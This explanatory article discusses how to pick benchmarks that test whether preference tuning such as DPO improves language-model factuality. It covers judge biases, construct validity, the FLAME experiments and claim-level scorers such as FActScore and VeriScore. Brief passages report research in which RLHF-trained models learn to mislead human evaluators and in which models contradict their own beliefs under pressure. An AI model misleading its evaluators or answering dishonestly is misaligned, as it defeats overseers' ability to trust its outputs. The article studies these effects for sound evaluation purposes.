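# Choosing a benchmark to test whether preference tuning improved factuality

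## What is preference tuning for factuality, and what is there to test?

A large language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations of a prompt and picking among them. Its first and longest stage of training, on an enormous body of text, teaches it to produce plausible continuations, which can be false. Developers therefore add later stages that make some kinds of answer more likely than others. In one of these, preference tuning, the developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, marks the better answer in each pair, and adjusts the model to make answers like it more probable. Developers who mark the more factual answer as better hope the model will state fewer falsehoods. Checking whether it does requires a test of factuality, a term that covers several different things.

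### From a pair of answers to a changed model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the loser). *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the two answers are "Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and most iconic city". A labeller who cares about truth makes "Canberra" the winner.

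Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, learns from a file of such pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler substitute for methods that first train a separate reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will like. For each pair, DPO computes a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big), \quad \text{where} \quad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

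The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the model from before preference tuning. The ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that value is close to 1.

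A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small one lets it move far away. At the first step the policy and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of "Canberra" and halves that of the Sydney sentence. The bracket becomes $\log 4$, or about 1.39. With $\beta = 1$ the loss drops to 0.22, and there is little left to gain from separating the two answers further. With $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is still 0.63, so training keeps pushing them apart. Rafailov and colleagues show that each update raises the probability of the winner, lowers that of the loser, and gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round.

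This form of DPO works offline, using pairs collected in advance. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training and a scorer grades them.

The DPO formula has no term for truth. If the two labels on the Australian pair were swapped, the same arithmetic would train the model to answer "Sydney". Anything the model learns about facts from DPO must therefore come from the person or program that chose the winning answer.

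### Making the pairs stand for factuality

Preference pairs for factuality are usually labelled without human annotators. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled several answers to each prompt from the model itself and gave each answer a truthfulness score. In one version, the score was the share of the answer's claims that a checking program found supported by Wikipedia. They then compared every pair of answers to the same prompt, marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and dropped ties. Ten short biographies of one person yield up to 45 pairs, so the 296 people in their training set could supply up to 13,320.

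The two answers in a pair built this way also differ in other respects, most obviously length. An answer that leaves out doubtful statements tends to be both more accurate and shorter, so a model can learn brevity from pairs meant to teach accuracy. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) addressed this when building DPO pairs. From ten sampled answers per prompt, they chose the pair with the widest gap in factual precision (the share of an answer's checkable claims that the evidence supports), requiring that the gap exceed 0.1 and the lengths differ by no more than about 10%. They discarded prompts that had no such pair.

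Chaduvula and colleagues started instead from an existing collection of general preference pairs. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label each answer as factual or hallucinated (containing made-up or false content). In some pairs, the preferred answer was labeled hallucinated and the rejected one factual, so they swapped the two.

### Why ordinary preferences do not do this

Most preference data records which answer an annotator liked better. Chaduvula and colleagues point out that an annotator may well prefer a confident sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital to the bare word "Canberra". Such errors enter the data when the annotator neither knows the answer nor looks it up, which is normal on harder questions.

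In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of model outputs and a separate group mark specific errors in them. Factual errors lowered the quality rating, but by far less than a refusal to answer did. In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make outputs more or less assertive, then compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful annotation. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the outputs were more assertive. Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality at 0.68, though this doesn't show which causes which.

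In the experiments in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants cared whether a chatbot's answers were correct, but they could barely tell which ones were. They rated correct answers as more accurate than incorrect ones by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, yet their trust fell sharply when they learned that an answer had been wrong.

Raters therefore judge answers by what they can see. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from models with web search, and checked whether the cited pages supported the claims in a subsample of roughly 800 conversations. Supporting citations were associated with a higher chance of winning the vote (a coefficient of 0.285 in the paper's statistical model), but so were irrelevant citations, almost as strongly (0.273). The analysis is correlational, but it suggests that voters were not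 opening the links.

Labellers with expertise seem to do better. On *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers compare answers to questions about the scientific literature, voters clearly favoured citations that matched the claims they stood next to. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of those comparisons and found that the researchers preferred fewer citations drawn from a wider spread of sources, though these effects changed the chance of winning by only a few percentage points. Who labels the pairs therefore matters a good deal, and so does what the prompts are about. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 conversations and found factual claims in only 12 responses. Nine of the 12 had at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes.

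Training on such labels passes the problem on to the model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method with a separate reward model, and found that it raised human approval without necessarily raising correctness. Evaluators accepted more wrong outputs as right after the model was trained. With ordinary DPO, Chaduvula and colleagues saw the hallucination rate rise in five of seven open-weight models (in Qwen2-7B from 18.2% to 23.8%, as judged by GPT-4o-mini) and fall in the other two. These results mean that nobody can assume a model has become more factual because people like its answers more, though they don't show that preference tuning harms factuality in general.

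### Factuality and its neighbours

Factuality here means that an answer's claims agree with facts about the world. People often use the same word for three other properties, and an answer can have one of these properties but lack another.

Faithfulness is agreement with a source text that the model was given. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and a user who asks where, according to the document, the Games took place. The answer "Paris" would be factual but unfaithful, while "on Mars" would be faithful but false. In practice, source texts are mostly accurate, so an unfaithful answer tends to be false as well. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates unfaithfulness with a summary in which the US drug regulator rejects an Ebola vaccine that, according to the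 source article, it approved. That summary is also untrue. This overlap probably explains why researchers often use "faithfulness" and "factuality" interchangeably. For example, *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses DPO pairs that reward consistency with a source text and describes the aim as "improved factuality".

Honesty is agreement between what a model states and what it holds to be true. Bang and colleagues also describe a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which names Tokyo when asked, after the Paris Games, about the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is out of date, so it fails on factuality, but the model has reported what it learned. Conversely, a model may give the right figure when asked neutrally and a different one when the prompt supplies a motive to mislead. *The MASK Benchmark*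 (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by treating a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its belief, then checking whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. Across 27 models, accuracy of belief rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). "Belief" may not be the right word for a consistent answer, but the two measurements still moved in opposite directions, so a gain in factuality cannot be read as a gain in honesty.

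A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though 30% of its answers are wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time but always sounds certain is more factual and worse calibrated, because it sounds just as certain when it is wrong. They also report that preference-based training can damage calibration even while accuracy improves.

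### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a set of prompts and a rule for scoring the answers. The scorer, which applies the rule, may be a person, another language model or a program that compares strings. The metric is the number that summarizes the scores, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly or the average factual precision.

The test prompts should be held out from training. Tian and colleagues had six questions about each medical condition, and a random split over questions could have put one about the symptoms of a stroke in the training set and one about its treatment in the test set. They instead split the medical questions by condition (150 for training, 50 for testing) and the biographies by person (296 and 59), so every test prompt concerned a subject absent from the preference pairs.

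Even a well-divided benchmark contains only some of the questions it might have contained, and another selection would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to express this. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a model that gets 70% of 400 questions right, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 400}$, about 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from roughly 65.5% to 74.5%. If the tuned version scores 75% and the two scores are treated as independent, the five-point gain has a margin of about 6.2 points either way and could be noise. But both versions answered the same questions, so Miller recommends analysing the difference question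 by question. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5, the margin shrinks to about 4.4 points, which is smaller than the gain.

The formula assumes that answers are scored right or wrong and that questions are unrelated. When each answer receives a fraction, as with factual precision, the standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$. When questions come in groups, like the six about each medical condition, the true uncertainty can be much larger. Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark.

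An error bar accounts only for chance, not for whether the score measures the right thing. Judging that requires distinguishing the target property, the training signal and the test score. In the biography experiment of Tian and colleagues, the target property is the truth of what the model writes about a person. The training signal, in the version that uses Wikipedia, is a ranking of sampled biographies by the share of their claims that the checking program found supported there. The test score comes from counts of correct and incorrect claims in biographies of 59 other people. People call all three "factuality", but they can differ. A true claim can be missing from Wikipedia, and a biography that says less can have a larger share of supported claims. A higher test score is evidence of improvement in the target property only to the extent that the score tracks that property, rather than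 something else the training signal rewarded.

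## Why should the benchmark measure the property that training targeted?

Developers use scores on a factuality benchmark's few hundred prompts to support a claim about how truthfully a model writes in general, but those scores may depend on something other than truthfulness. Psychologists have the same problem with personality traits, which they cannot observe directly and must infer from questionnaires. People's answers may depend on something else, such as a wish to look good. The degree to which a test measures the intended property is called its construct validity.

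### How valid are existing benchmarks?

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how carefully researchers make this step from score to claim. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o-mini screened out unsuitable articles, which left 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each one, the reviewers recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which task and metric it used, and what evidence its creators gave that the task and metric measured it well.

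Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the property they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the property had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are somewhat uncertain because two reviewers who coded the same 46 articles agreed moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at a conference.

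In their review, Bean and colleagues recommend that a benchmark measure "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". They give the example of a benchmark that requires a strict output format, which can cause a model to lose the point for a correct answer. This advice is important for preference tuning, which often changes the length, tone and layout of answers as well as their content. If a benchmark's score depends on length, tone or layout, it can rise or fall even when the accuracy of the model's claims hasn't changed.

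A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. Benchmarks that measure the same property should rank models more similarly than benchmarks that measure different properties. But safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, and capability benchmarks often agreed about as well across labels such as "knowledge" and "reasoning" as within them. In some cases, a shared answer format predicted agreement better than a shared label did. Accuracy on BBQ, which developers report as a test of social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks.

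Desai and colleagues add that weak agreement doesn't prove either benchmark invalid, since two research groups may have used the same word for two legitimate properties. A developer who picks a benchmark by its name could therefore still measure a different property from the one that training targeted.

Capability benchmarks may agree strongly because larger models do better on nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate this effect from capabilities, using results from a public leaderboard of open models. Social scientists usually explain test scores by a few hidden factors, but in these data the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. Computer scientists usually predict scores from scale and ignore measurement error. Kearns combined the two approaches in a statistical model where size influences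 capabilities, and capabilities influence scores with some error. This model fitted the results better than the hidden-factor model, after allowing for complexity, and predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than the scale-based one.

This matters for testing preference tuning, although Kearns doesn't say so. Tuning doesn't change a model's size. If two benchmarks agree on a leaderboard mainly because larger models score higher on both, that agreement is almost no evidence that both would respond to tuning. A developer needs to know what besides size affects each score.

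### What a gain is worth as evidence

A matched benchmark is one whose score changes when, and only when, the target property changes. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates its value. Suppose there are 100 tuning methods, of which 50 make a model more factual and 50 change only its style. Before any test, a given method has a 50% chance of being a real improvement.

Suppose a developer tests 100 tuning methods, of which 50 improve factuality and 50 only change style. A well-matched benchmark might show a gain for 80% of the real improvements and 10% of the style changes, or 40 and 5 methods. A method that shows a gain then has a 40/45, or 89%, chance of having improved factuality. A poorly matched benchmark might show a gain for 60% of the real improvements and 50% of the style changes, or 30 and 25 methods. The chance is then 30/55, or 55%, which is only slightly higher than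 the 50% chance before the evaluation.

Bayes' theorem gives the same result for any starting belief:

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid \text{gain})}{P(\text{style} \mid \text{gain})} = \frac{P(\text{gain} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{gain} \mid \text{style})} \times \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{style})}$$

The first fraction on the right, which measures the strength of the evidence, is 0.8/0.1 = 8 for the matched benchmark and 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for the poorly matched one. A sceptic who gives the method a 20% chance beforehand would raise that to 67% after a gain on the matched benchmark, but only to 23% after a gain on the other.

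A poorly matched benchmark makes two kinds of error more common. In a false success, the developer announces better factuality when only the style has changed. This happens for 25 of the 50 style changes with the poorly matched benchmark and for 5 with the matched one. In a missed success, the score doesn't move, so the developer abandons a method that works. This happens for 20 of the 50 real improvements with the poorly matched benchmark and for 10 with the matched one. A flat score on the poorly matched benchmark is also weak evidence that the method failed. It lowers the chance that the method works from 50% to only 44%, while a flat score on the matched benchmark lowers it to 18%.

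Adding more questions doesn't fix this. If longer answers score higher on the benchmark, a larger sample will only detect that effect more reliably, and the rate of false successes may go up. Adding more poorly matched benchmarks can help, but in this example it would take twelve of them, all showing gains and with independent errors, to equal the evidence from one matched benchmark. Benchmarks that reward the same style don't have independent errors.

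### Models that judges liked more and that were less accurate

The most common mismatch in this field is training a model for factuality but testing it for general helpfulness. AlpacaEval, a widely used helpfulness benchmark, has about 800 varied instructions. Two models answer each instruction, a language model judges which answer is better, and a model's score is its win rate.

Chen and colleagues measured helpfulness and factuality on the same prompts, drawn from six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. They compared two reasoning models from early 2025, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with similar models that don't. To measure helpfulness, they had GPT-4o judge the answers using AlpacaEval's instructions. To measure factuality, they used VeriScore, a program that checks an answer's claims against web search results.

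GPT-4o preferred the reasoning model QwQ-32B to its counterpart Qwen 2.5 32B in 68.0% of comparisons, averaged over the six sets, but QwQ-32B's factual precision was far lower, at 38.3% against 51.4%. DeepSeek-R1 won 55.0% of its comparisons with DeepSeek-V3, and its precision was 44.7% against 55.0%. On each of the six sets, both reasoning models won more than half of their comparisons but had lower precision than their counterparts.

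QwQ's answers contained more supported claims (27.3 on average, against 21.9), which could justify its wins, since a reader got more true information along with the extra errors. DeepSeek-R1's wins can't be justified this way, because its answers had fewer supported claims than V3's (27.0 against 30.7) as well as lower precision. Neither can QwQ's wins on Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult prompts. There the two Qwen models gave almost the same number of supported claims, and QwQ's precision was 13.9% against 22.6%, but GPT-4o still preferred QwQ three times out of four.

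Nobody had trained these reasoning models to be more factual. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models' developers concentrated on mathematics and code and overlooked factuality. The comparison is therefore evidence about the two tests, and it shows that a win rate can rise while factual precision falls by ten points or more. All the scoring was automatic, because the researchers found human checking too expensive. GPT-4o may have been right about helpfulness, since QwQ's answers may well have been clearer or better organised, but a developer who read the 68% as a sign of better factuality would have been mistaken.

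### FLAME: more factual training data, less factual model

An older experiment produced a more surprising failure with preference pairs meant to teach factuality. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to get Llama-2 7B, a small Meta model, to write more accurate biographies. They measured accuracy with FActScore, the percentage of a biography's claims that Wikipedia supports. The original model scored 39.1, and it scored 55.4 when it could retrieve relevant passages before writing.

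This suggested an easy way to make preference pairs. The researchers marked the biography written with retrieval as the winner and the one written without it as the loser. They first trained the model in the ordinary way on the retrieval-backed biographies, then trained it on the pairs with DPO. When they tested the model without retrieval, its FActScore was 23.5, and the average number of errors per biography had risen from 22.0 to 34.9.

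Lin and colleagues think the likely cause is that the winning biographies contained facts the model didn't know. DPO makes text like the winners more probable, and these winners were full of specific details from the retrieved passages. The model learned to produce that sort of detail, but it had no passages at test time, so it made the details up. A second set of pairs supports this explanation. These pairs used only biographies the model had written unaided, ranked by FActScore, so the winners drew only on what the model already knew. Training on them with DPO raised the score to 41.6.

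The winning responses were more factual than the losing ones on average, but the model still got worse. A developer who checked the quality of the pairs, or whether the model now favoured the winning responses, would have found nothing wrong. Only a test of the tuned model's output could reveal the problem.

Lin and colleagues then designed a fuller method for the much larger Llama-2 70B. They compared it with a standard recipe that first trains the model on 3,200 human-written answers, then applies DPO to pairs of answers that the model itself has ranked by how well they follow the instruction. For prompts that call for facts, the new method's first stage uses the model's own answers instead of human ones, to avoid teaching it unfamiliar facts. For the same prompts, the DPO stage adds pairs that a fact-checking program has ranked by the share of correct claims.

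The researchers used AlpacaEval to measure helpfulness and the Biography set, in which the model writes biographies of 183 people, to measure factuality. The table shows win rates against the standard recipe, so that recipe scores 50% by definition.

| Version of Llama-2 70B | AlpacaEval win rate | FActScore on Biography | Correct claims per biography | Errors per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
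| Meta's own chat version | 66.2% | 33.2 | 23.4 | 43.6 |
| First stage of the standard recipe only | 27.1% | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Standard recipe | 50.0% | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| Standard first stage, then DPO on factual pairs only | 40.8% | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Full FLAME method | 51.2% | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

The full method's 51.2% win rate on AlpacaEval is indistinguishable from a tie, because with 805 prompts the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.8 percentage points. On Biography, however, FActScore rose by 5.6 points over the standard recipe, and errors fell by almost a fifth while the number of correct claims rose slightly. A developer who had run only AlpacaEval would have missed this improvement, partly because of the benchmark's prompts. Lin and colleagues used a model to sort the AlpacaEval instructions, and it classed only 241 of them as requiring a factual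 answer. The rest ask for things like stories and advice, where a change in factuality is unlikely to affect the result.

The Biography results showed that the method made the model more accurate at the task, and the AlpacaEval results showed that the model hadn't become less helpful. The size of the Biography gain deserves some caution, because the program that ranked the factual pairs works much like FActScore.

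The other rows show both kinds of error. Meta's chat version has the highest win rate in the table and the lowest FActScore. The judge preferred the standard recipe to its own first stage in 72.9% of direct comparisons, even though the second stage lowered FActScore on biographies from 44.7 to 42.3. On the 241 factual AlpacaEval prompts, the second stage raised the score from 38.6 to 41.6. The version trained on factual pairs alone did much better than the standard recipe on Biography but lost to it on AlpacaEval, so a developer looking only at the win rate would have rejected it.

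A benchmark may not measure the property that training targeted, even if both are described as "truthful". Lin and colleagues tested their models on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and found no significant differences between them. They suggest that this is because they had trained the models for long answers, while the multiple-choice questions involve short ones.

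### What preference judges reward

Helpfulness is broader than accuracy, so some disagreement between a win rate and a factuality score is legitimate. But judges' scores also depend on features that have little to do with either. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Style Outweighs Substance* by altering one model's answers and having GPT-4o-mini judge them again. When they changed one important fact in each answer by hand, for example by turning "always" into "never", the model's score fell by 13%. It fell by 63% when the answers were compressed with an instruction to keep every factual claim, and by 96% when they were rewritten in a sarcastic tone.

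These percentages aren't quite comparable, since sarcasm affects every sentence of an answer and a changed fact affects one. Still, a developer who wants to detect wrong facts should worry about a judge that penalizes brevity almost five times as heavily as wrong facts. Feuer and colleagues also had four judge models separately mark style, correctness and other qualities. The style marks correlated almost perfectly with the overall verdict (0.999), the correctness marks less so (0.88), and the conciseness marks hardly at all (0.11).

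The same paper compares how different benchmarks scored eight leading models. Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses a preference judge much as AlpacaEval does, correlated at 0.81 with votes from human users, but at only 0.40 and 0.51 with two sets of questions that have known correct answers. Eight models is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that the judge was imitating human preferences, as its designers intended.

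*Judging the Judges* (2026) found that newer judges still have biases, though not always the same ones as earlier judges. The order of the two answers, a well-known source of bias in earlier judges, hardly affected the five judge models it examined. Formatting affected them much more. On 30 pairs with identical content, four of the five judges chose the markdown version over plain prose between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time.

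*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for testing judges, instead found that judges favoured whichever answer came first on every criterion, including truthfulness. When human annotators called two answers equal and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. The size of this length bias depended heavily on the judge. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than humans did, while the small model Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less than humans did. A developer therefore can't rely on one standard correction for length.

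Some of these biases concern the features that factuality training tends to change. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists a preference for confident statements over hedged ones, for answers with citations, correct or not, and for specific details such as numbers and technical terms. A model that learns to avoid false claims may hedge more and leave out details it is unsure of. Lin and colleagues saw this when they asked for a biography of Marianne McAndrew, an obscure subject. The standard model wrote a detailed answer with many errors, and the full method produced a shorter one. A judge with these biases would tend to prefer the detailed answer, making a missed success likely. It would also tend to favour a model that had learned to sound specific and confident, which can lead to a false success.

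A judge can pass a quality check and still have this weakness. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that judges comparing answers to questions about images tended to prefer the more informative answer, whether or not it matched the picture. In the original test data, the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of cases, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that it was misleading in half of the cases, accuracy fell to barely above chance. Much of the judges' earlier accuracy had come from the more informative answer usually being right. If the same holds for text, a judge that agrees well with humans on ordinary answers could fail on pairs where the more informative answer is false, and those pairs matter most in a test of factuality.

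Like preference judges, reward models favour longer responses, according to the literature that *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) summarises. A developer who trains with such a reward model and tests with a preference judge may see the win rate rise largely because the answers are longer.

AlpacaEval wouldn't be a factuality benchmark even if its judge had no bias about length or style, because the judge would still weigh accuracy against clarity, completeness and tone, and most of its prompts don't require facts.

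### Does a narrow test hide side effects?

A reasonable objection is that testing only for factuality would not show whether the model had become terse, evasive or dull. In the table above, DPO on factual pairs alone gave a FActScore of 47.1, which looks like a clear improvement on the standard recipe, but the AlpacaEval judge preferred the standard recipe's answers about three times out of five, a loss that a Biography score does not measure.

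The objection is right that training for factuality can make a model worse in other ways, and this is a reason to add a second test that checks for such losses. This guardrail test can be broad, and AlpacaEval is a sensible choice. But this isn't a reason to replace the matched test, because the broad one can't show whether factuality improved.

Win rate and factual precision should not be combined into one score. QwQ-32B finished 18 points above an even win rate and 13.1 points below its counterpart in factual precision. Adding these together would give a net gain of almost 5 points, even though the model made far more unsupported claims. Bean and colleagues similarly recommend measuring the components of a property separately, because a single total is harder to interpret.

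The right benchmark depends on the claim. If a developer claims that people will prefer the tuned model's answers, the benchmark should compare preferences, ideally with human judges, and FActScore should be used to check that factuality hasn't dropped. AlpacaEval can suit that claim, but it is a poor match for the claim that a model has become more factual.

### When the objective itself is the problem

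Matching the benchmark to the training objective can't make up for a badly chosen objective. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) review 373 studies of evaluation and safety. They argue that benchmark scores and training rewards are both proxies for something developers care about but can't measure directly, and that both can stop tracking it when developers optimise hard. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Ulurmak and Kurban use the parallel to organise the evidence and don't claim that all the failures they collected have one cause.

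A benchmark can match what training rewarded and still miss part of what makes a factual answer good. Suppose a developer uses factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true, as both the training reward and the test metric. A biography that reads, in full, "Marie Curie was a scientist" would score 100% on both, though it tells the reader almost nothing about Curie. The mistake is treating "makes no false claims" as a full description of a good factual answer. The developer should therefore describe the target property in words before choosing either the training signal or the test, and ask whether a useless answer could satisfy that description.

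## How do benchmarks score the facts in long answers?

A long answer usually contains both true and false statements, often in the same sentence. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), people checked biographies written by ChatGPT and found that about 40% of the sentences contained both. A single right-or-wrong score would hide this, so the main benchmarks for long answers score each claim separately.

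### From a biography to a score

Suppose a model answers the prompt "Tell me a bio of Marie Curie" with two sentences: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won Nobel Prizes in physics and biology, and her courage still inspires us all." A typical scorer grades this answer in five steps.

1. A language model splits the text into short claims: Curie was born in Warsaw, Curie was born in 1867, Curie won a Nobel Prize in physics, Curie won a Nobel Prize in biology, and Curie's courage still inspires everyone. It replaces "she" with the name, because the later steps look at each claim on its own.
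2. The scorer drops the claim about courage, since no evidence could settle it.
3. A search program looks for passages about each remaining claim, either in a copy of Wikipedia or on the web.
4. A language model reads each claim next to its passages and labels it supported or unsupported. The first three claims pass. The fourth fails, because Curie's second prize was in chemistry.
5. A formula turns the labels into a score. Three of the four claims have support, so factual precision is 0.75.

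The scorer does this for every prompt and averages the results. Small choices change the score. For example, if the scorer had kept the remark about courage and labelled it unsupported, precision would have been 3/5, or 0.60.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

If an answer makes $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, its factual precision is

$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

and a model's FActScore is the average of $P$ over the prompts that it answers, with Wikipedia as the evidence. The average leaves out prompts on which the model abstains, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about obscure people. Min and colleagues assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these roughly meet the assumptions.

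The formula in the FActScore paper has no term for length, but the released program offers a penalty for short answers. By default, it multiplies the score of an answer with $n$ claims by $e^{1-10/n}$ when $n$ is below ten. An answer with five claims, all supported, then scores 0.37 instead of 1.00. Two published FActScores are therefore comparable only if both include the penalty or both omit it.

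Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024, together with a prompt set called LongFact. According to Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, SAFE takes over FActScore's instructions for extracting claims and adds two steps, one that rewrites vague claims and one that drops irrelevant ones. It checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. It also has a different formula, F1@K, which rewards an answer for containing enough supported claims as well as for avoiding unsupported ones:

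$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad \text{F1@}K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

An answer counts as complete once it has $K$ supported claims. Recall, $R_K$, is the number of supported claims in the answer divided by $K$, capped at 1. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. It is 0 for an answer with no supported claims.

VeriScore, by Song and colleagues, still uses Google Search and F1@K but extracts only verifiable claims. It defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with the details needed to identify who or what is involved. Advice, opinions and fiction should yield no claims, and in practice they yield few. For example, the extractor found 0.03 claims per sentence in GPT-4's short stories, compared with about two per sentence in its biographies. The extractor reads each sentence with its neighbours,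 so it can resolve pronouns without a separate rewriting step.

VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" if search results either contradict it or leave it undecided, so an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and left the rest undecided. Because contradictions were so rare, the researchers merged them with the undecided claims.

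### What the prompts ask

A scorer can be run on any set of prompts that call for facts, but the score depends on the prompts. VeriScore results for one untuned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, varied considerably across the six prompt sets that Chen and colleagues used.

| Prompt set | What it asks for | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|
| Biography | A biography of one of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, some famous and some obscure | 25.9% |
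| LongFact | Several paragraphs about a specific thing, in 250 questions that GPT-4 wrote | 60.0% |
| FAVA | Information that requires factual knowledge, in 141 queries from several collections | 48.3% |
| AlpacaFact | Answers to the 241 fact-seeking instructions in AlpacaEval | 60.2% |
| FactBench-Hard | Answers to 532 prompts from real chats, chosen because models had hallucinated on them | 53.3% |
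| FACTORY-Hard | Answers to difficult questions that people had verified | 22.2% |

The 250 LongFact questions come from a larger set, which *IUQ* (2026) puts at 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. *FactBench* (2024) keeps only prompts whose answers can be checked with Google Search.

A model that does well on one kind of prompt may do badly on another. In Song and colleagues' comparison of 16 models, the small model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat scored higher than Vicuna-7B on ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations (57.9 to 51.3), but lower on biographies (14.1 to 23.0). A developer who has tuned a model on biographies therefore needs to test it on other kinds of prompts to support a claim about factuality in general.

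Tests that use a prompt set with the same name can still differ. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used a version of LongFact regenerated in 2026 and found that an unchanged model's scores shifted by about 19 points. They advise comparing models only within the same evaluation.

### Why precision and F1@K can disagree

Suppose answer A makes 5 claims, all supported, and answer B makes 40, of which 32 are supported. Answers C and D are shorter versions of B that a tuned model might write. The table uses $K = 32$, the value Song and colleagues used for LongFact.

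| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: very short | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| B: long | 40 | 32 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| C: B without most of its doubtful claims | 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| D: B without six of its errors | 34 | 32 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A scores higher than B on precision but far lower on F1@32. With FActScore's length penalty, B would also score higher, at 0.80 compared with 0.37 for A.

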